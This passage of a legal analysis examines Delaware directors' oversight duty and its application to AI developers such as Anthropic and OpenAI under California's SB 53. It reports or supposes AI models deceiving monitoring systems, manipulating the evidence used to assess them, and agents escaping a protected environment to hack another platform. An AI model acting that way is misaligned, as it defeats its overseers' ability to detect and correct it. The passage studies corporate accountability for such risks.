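If directors are liable only for warnings they knew about, they may prefer to hear fewer of them. Shapira argues that they have strong reasons to stay ignorant of how a company earns its profits. Much of their pay is in stock, which gains value when profits rise, and they can deny knowledge if those profits turn out to have come from wrongdoing. Boeing's directors did benefit from not knowing. The stockholders described several employees, some of them whistleblowers, who said they had suffered retaliation, but Zurn set those accounts aside in a footnote because nobody alleged that the board knew of them.

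The main reply is in the same footnote, where Zurn added that the stockholders had not alleged that the board failed in bad faith to build a system that would have told it about these employees. If Boeing's board had refused to set up such a system, its ignorance could have become the basis of a reporting-system claim. Shapira therefore sees such claims as corporate law's answer to willful blindness. He also cites Stavros Gadinis and Amelia Miazad, who find that opening lines of communication to the board encourages better oversight.

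Boeing's two cases are good evidence for this reply. The directors who had received almost no safety reports settled, in what Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* calls Delaware's largest oversight settlement, while those who had received years of bad news won before trial. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the firm that defended Boeing's directors, advise boards to keep detailed records of what they heard and how they responded. Despite the partners' connection to the case, the outcome still supports their advice. Detailed reports carry little legal risk for a board that intends to respond.

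A board that does not want to respond to warnings is better off with a respectable reporting system that gives it little information than with no system at all. According to Shapira, Jennifer Arlen described the early oversight duty as an "anemic" obligation to install some system that reported to someone in the organization. *Marchand* required more for mission-critical risks, but judges still leave the design to directors. At SolarWinds, the committee responsible for cybersecurity did not report to the full board on the subject before the attack, but the claim failed because the committee had met, heard from managers and was not a sham. Shapira distinguishes directors who delegate a subject so that experts can sift the information and report back from directors who delegate it because they never want to hear about it. The distinction is sound, but the minutes can look the same in both cases.

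### Finding the evidence

Directors' private messages can show how they handled a warning. Before 2025, Delaware judges were increasingly willing to let stockholders inspect such messages, and in 2019 one ordered Facebook to produce directors' and executives' emails. In *A New Caremark Era*, Shapira (2021) argued that better access to records helped stockholders show that a board had known of a critical problem or had never discussed it. He also thought the prospect of inspection probably improved the flow of information inside companies.

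The March 2025 amendments to section 220 ended most of that access. Stockholders who want anything beyond formal board records now generally have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary. If a board keeps no minutes, a judge can still order the company to produce an equivalent record. But the change favors boards with polished formal records. As Shapira had pointed out, lawyers can edit minutes afterward, while messages sent at the time often show more accurately what directors were thinking.

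Most oversight claims were already failing before stockholders lost this access. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella (2022), in *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw*, counted 21 published trial court rulings on motions to dismiss. Claims survived in four of the first nine, over the fourteen months after *Marchand*, but in only one of the next twelve, the 2021 Boeing case. All five surviving claims involved a breach of regulations. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and the two lawyers' firm later helped defend Boeing's directors. But Shiman (2025), in *Oversizing Caremark*, an independent and much broader study of every Delaware oversight case since 1996, also concluded that the courts rarely hold directors liable under this duty.

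Rulings since then have gone both ways. The claim against Regions' directors survived in 2025. In 2026 the court dismissed a claim against the directors of B. Riley Financial over a failed investment. Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, reports that the court refused to extend the oversight duty to detecting misconduct by outsiders. As of early 2025, according to Shapira, stockholders had not won at trial in any of the prominent cases that had survived dismissal since *Marchand*.

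A low success rate does not necessarily mean that directors can ignore the duty. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella suggest that claims may have failed more often after 2020 because boards had responded to *Marchand* by improving their oversight. Boeing's board fits that explanation because it adopted many of its reforms to settle the first suit, then used them to defeat the second.

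## Can the leaders of an AI company shield themselves from safety information?

Delaware's duty of oversight applies to the leaders of Delaware companies, wherever those companies do business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes itself as a Delaware public benefit corporation in its *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by its conduct. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also a Delaware company (Delaware Public Media, 2025). In October 2025, it turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

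Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about self-improving AI, says almost all the companies closest to building it are also ordinary Delaware corporations. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law would mostly govern claims against its directors.

### Who can sue

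Under Delaware's statute, only stockholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance interests. At a listed company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. This minimum probably does not apply to an oversight claim, which rests on the ordinary duty of loyalty. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, which gave it many more stockholders who might sue, though generally only over conduct after they bought their shares.

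Those stockholders would still have to establish demand futility, and the structure of Anthropic's board could make that difficult. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the company fills its seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects three directors. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, who needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

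A stockholder who wanted to sue an Anthropic founder for hiding a danger from the board would have to cast doubt on the impartiality of four directors. Even if the stockholder disqualified all three whom the founders can elect, which is not automatic, they would need one more. At Blue Bell, a single director's ties to the founding family decided this question, and at Anthropic it could depend on the director in the seventh seat.

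The trust could also act, but Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that it cannot make the directors' everyday decisions and may not be able to remove a majority of them. Outside stockholders can rarely force the trustees to act. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), stockholders can enforce the trust's terms only if they hold 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit.

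OpenAI's foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also monitor the company every quarter and do not depend on stockholders to discover a problem. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said she would sue if necessary.

### Is AI safety a matter of law or of business?

Stockholders have the best chance of winning an oversight case when the danger is both mission-critical and a legal risk. Anthropic sells little except AI models and services built on them, which makes it the closest match to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so their directors could argue that a dangerous model threatens only part of the business.

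The Stanford Law School post rejects that defense for companies that rely on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly modifies how it improves itself, with little human review. If such a system maintains every product a company sells, one failure could damage them all, so a diversified company may have more to lose than a company with one product. This is a good argument about companies that really run this way, but it does not show that a chatbot is mission-critical to an advertising company. Still, Boeing's production of military aircraft as well did not protect its directors.

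Whether safety is a legal risk depends on which laws apply. Food and aviation companies must follow detailed safety regulations, but AI developers face far fewer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes some on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent.

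Under a provision that FindLaw reproduces, SB 53 also requires a large developer to let certain employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not show it to that person. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that only a select group of employees can use the channel to report catastrophic risks, though all employees can probably use it to report violations of the law. A director of a covered company can't lawfully opt out of receiving these reports altogether. But the reports include only what employees choose to submit, and up to three months could pass before directors see one.

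These duties concern disclosure more than safety itself. SB 53 penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own published framework, which makes some voluntary promises legally binding but also gives companies a reason to promise less. It does not forbid a developer to release a dangerous model. If a release is consistent with the framework and the company has made the required reports, the decision to release the model will usually remain a business judgment.

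OpenAI's directors have less freedom here than most. In the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), which settled the state's review of the restructuring, OpenAI accepted a charter provision that lets its directors consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of the 20 concessions that the two states obtained. Under the provision, a director would find it hard to defend ignoring a danger on the ground that fixing it cost too much.

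### The case for and against existing exposure

The Stanford Law School post argues that boards deploying self-improving AI already face oversight liability. A company can choose to run such a system without permanent logs or human approval of changes, often because monitoring is expensive. After enough changes, nobody can reconstruct what the system did, so managers have nothing to audit or report to the board. If directors knew that a design would have this effect and approved it without demanding controls, their later ignorance would result from their own decision.

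This could plausibly establish bad faith, but only if the directors received that advice. The post concedes that no court has yet treated the safety of self-improving AI as a mission-critical risk, and that Delaware courts have not automatically extended that category to software. It also takes the SolarWinds dismissal as a warning that stockholders will struggle in court if the records show directors discussing self-improvement as a way to save money. The post therefore urges companies' lawyers to present self-improvement to the board as a safety and compliance matter. A board that wanted less exposure might prefer to call it a cost-saving measure, but that description would not help much where SB 53 applies, because a court can read the statute itself.

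Directors whose lawyer never mentioned SB 53 may have ignored no warning, but stockholders could still bring a reporting-system claim against them if they never tried to arrange regular reports on a mission-critical legal duty. The post is therefore too generous to these directors when it concludes that only a board that heard about SB 53 and ignored it "has a bad faith problem".

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, takes a more restrained view in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that AI changes only how people prove bad faith, not the standard for it. He focuses mainly on boards that use AI to monitor their companies. Directors cannot consciously disregard a warning that the AI system never gave them. But if they learn that the system is missing problems, continuing to rely on it may suggest bad faith.

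That point applies especially to AI developers, because some of them plan to use their own models as monitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems. It also warns that very capable models might manipulate the evidence used to assess them. A sudden fall in alerts could therefore mean that a model is hiding problems, and directors who know this have a reason to ask about it.

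### Three employees and one dangerous model

Suppose three employees of an AI developer incorporated in Delaware and based in California each know one thing. A tester has found that a model deceived the company's monitoring system during ordinary work, in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. A lawyer knows that SB 53 requires the company to report such an incident within 15 days. A product manager knows that customers are using the model. The company reports nothing, and the model later causes an accident that costs the company a lot of money.

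**No channel reaches the board.** The collective knowledge doctrine matters most if the three employees never share what they know. A court that follows *Bank of New England* could combine what they knew and find that the company knew it had a reportable incident involving a model in use. The D.C. Circuit would want proof that somebody was culpable for keeping the information apart. Neither approach would let a court combine three employees' innocent knowledge into a corporate intent to break the law. But the state may be able to penalize the late report without combining their knowledge, because the deadline runs from the developer's discovery of the incident and a court could impute the tester's discovery to the company.

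The directors would face a reporting-system claim much like the one against Blue Bell's board. SB 53 required the company to build a reporting channel to its directors, so those who never checked whether it existed would have even more trouble showing a good-faith effort.

**An executive withholds the report.** Suppose the employees do compare notes and send a joint report to an executive, who hides it from the board. One person now knows everything, so ordinary imputation is enough to treat the company as knowing it too. If the executive deliberately misses the deadline, a court can also impute that intent to the company. The executive has breached the duty of oversight that officers owe under the *McDonald's* ruling, but the board will usually decide whether to sue.

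The directors would probably be safe if they had a working system and no reason to think the executive was bypassing it. They would not be safe if they had asked the executive to keep such reports from them. That request would be evidence of bad faith and of the deliberate avoidance that willful blindness requires. The tester can also bypass the executive through the anonymous channel.

**The board reads the report and does nothing.** The stockholders' red-flag claim is strongest here because the directors know of a legal deadline and let it pass. The stockholders would still have to show that the directors' inaction caused the loss. A penalty for not reporting results directly from that inaction. For losses from the accident, the stockholders would need to show that a proper response would probably have prevented it.

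The same claim would be far weaker without the reporting rule, because a report that a lawful model is dangerous resembles the cybersecurity warnings at SolarWinds.

**The board reads the report and managers are acting on it.** If managers restrict the model and try to correct it while the board follows their progress, the 2026 Boeing ruling would probably protect the directors even if the correction fails. The ruling would not excuse the missing report to the state, since filing a report, unlike fixing a model, doesn't take several attempts. If the directors let managers delay the filing until after a profitable launch, they would be closer to the Regions Bank directors, who allegedly tolerated illegal practices while the bank replaced the revenue from them.

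### What AI companies' boards have arranged to hear

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, although Stokel-Walker reports that people still dispute what happened. The episode is therefore weak evidence that anyone hid a safety problem, but it shows that directors may be able to do little about an executive they distrust, even when they have the legal power to fire that person.

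The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can now halt a release, even of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal group assesses the risks, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The conditions listed in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) require that at least two foundation directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board.

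The committee belongs to the foundation, so what it hears does not automatically reach every director of the commercial company, and those directors have their own duty of oversight. Many people sit on both boards, which should help the boards share information. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the same overlap could make it hard for foundation directors to ignore potential profits. She also said outsiders can't easily tell how well the company is governed, because it doesn't have to publish much.

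Sharma reports that Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. Under the scaling policy that took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report on the models' risks, then promptly send it to the full board and the trust, along with their decision and the staff's internal feedback. The board therefore normally learns of the decision after they make it. The board itself must approve the report only when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

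Staff can also report violations of the policy, anonymously if they wish. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports, including any that investigators could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer must go to at least one director. At least 200 employees see the full risk reports, so it would be hard for a few executives to keep the contents secret.

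On paper, this goes well beyond what Blue Bell's board had. Managers cannot simply decide to tell the directors nothing, and a stockholder would have trouble alleging that the company had no reporting system. The weak point is the investigation, because if managers wrongly dismiss a report of serious danger, the board may not learn of it until the next quarterly update, and the directors would then have to notice the mistake.

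### The lawsuits of November 2026

According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026, to block the companies' development of AI models. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI in July, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. They also allege that OpenAI did not discover this until days later.

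The suit is against the companies under California's unfair competition law, so the court does not have to decide whether any director breached the duty of oversight. Still, the alleged delay shows a limit of the law on both corporate knowledge and board oversight. If no employee knew about the escape, a court would have no employee knowledge to combine, and nobody could have warned the board. Stockholders suing the directors would need to show that they had made no good-faith effort to learn whether the company could detect such an escape, and a delay of a few days would not prove that.

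The groups also quote the companies' leaders on the dangers of AI, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who estimated about a 25 percent chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". They also cite a warning in Anthropic's amended securities filing that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Stockholders could use such statements to argue that safety is mission-critical. The statements would be much less useful as red flags, because a director can't learn from a general prediction of disaster which model needs attention or what law the company is breaking.

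A derivative suit against Alphabet's board resembles a traditional oversight case more than a case about catastrophic risk. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports that a stockholder accuses the directors of ignoring signs that Alphabet was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. Because the stockholder alleges violations of existing law and costly litigation as a result, the suit avoids the hardest question about AI safety. The directors could answer that an infringement suit does not prove that a company broke the law. The case is in federal court in California, so a judge outside Delaware may be among the first to apply Delaware's duty of oversight to an AI developer.
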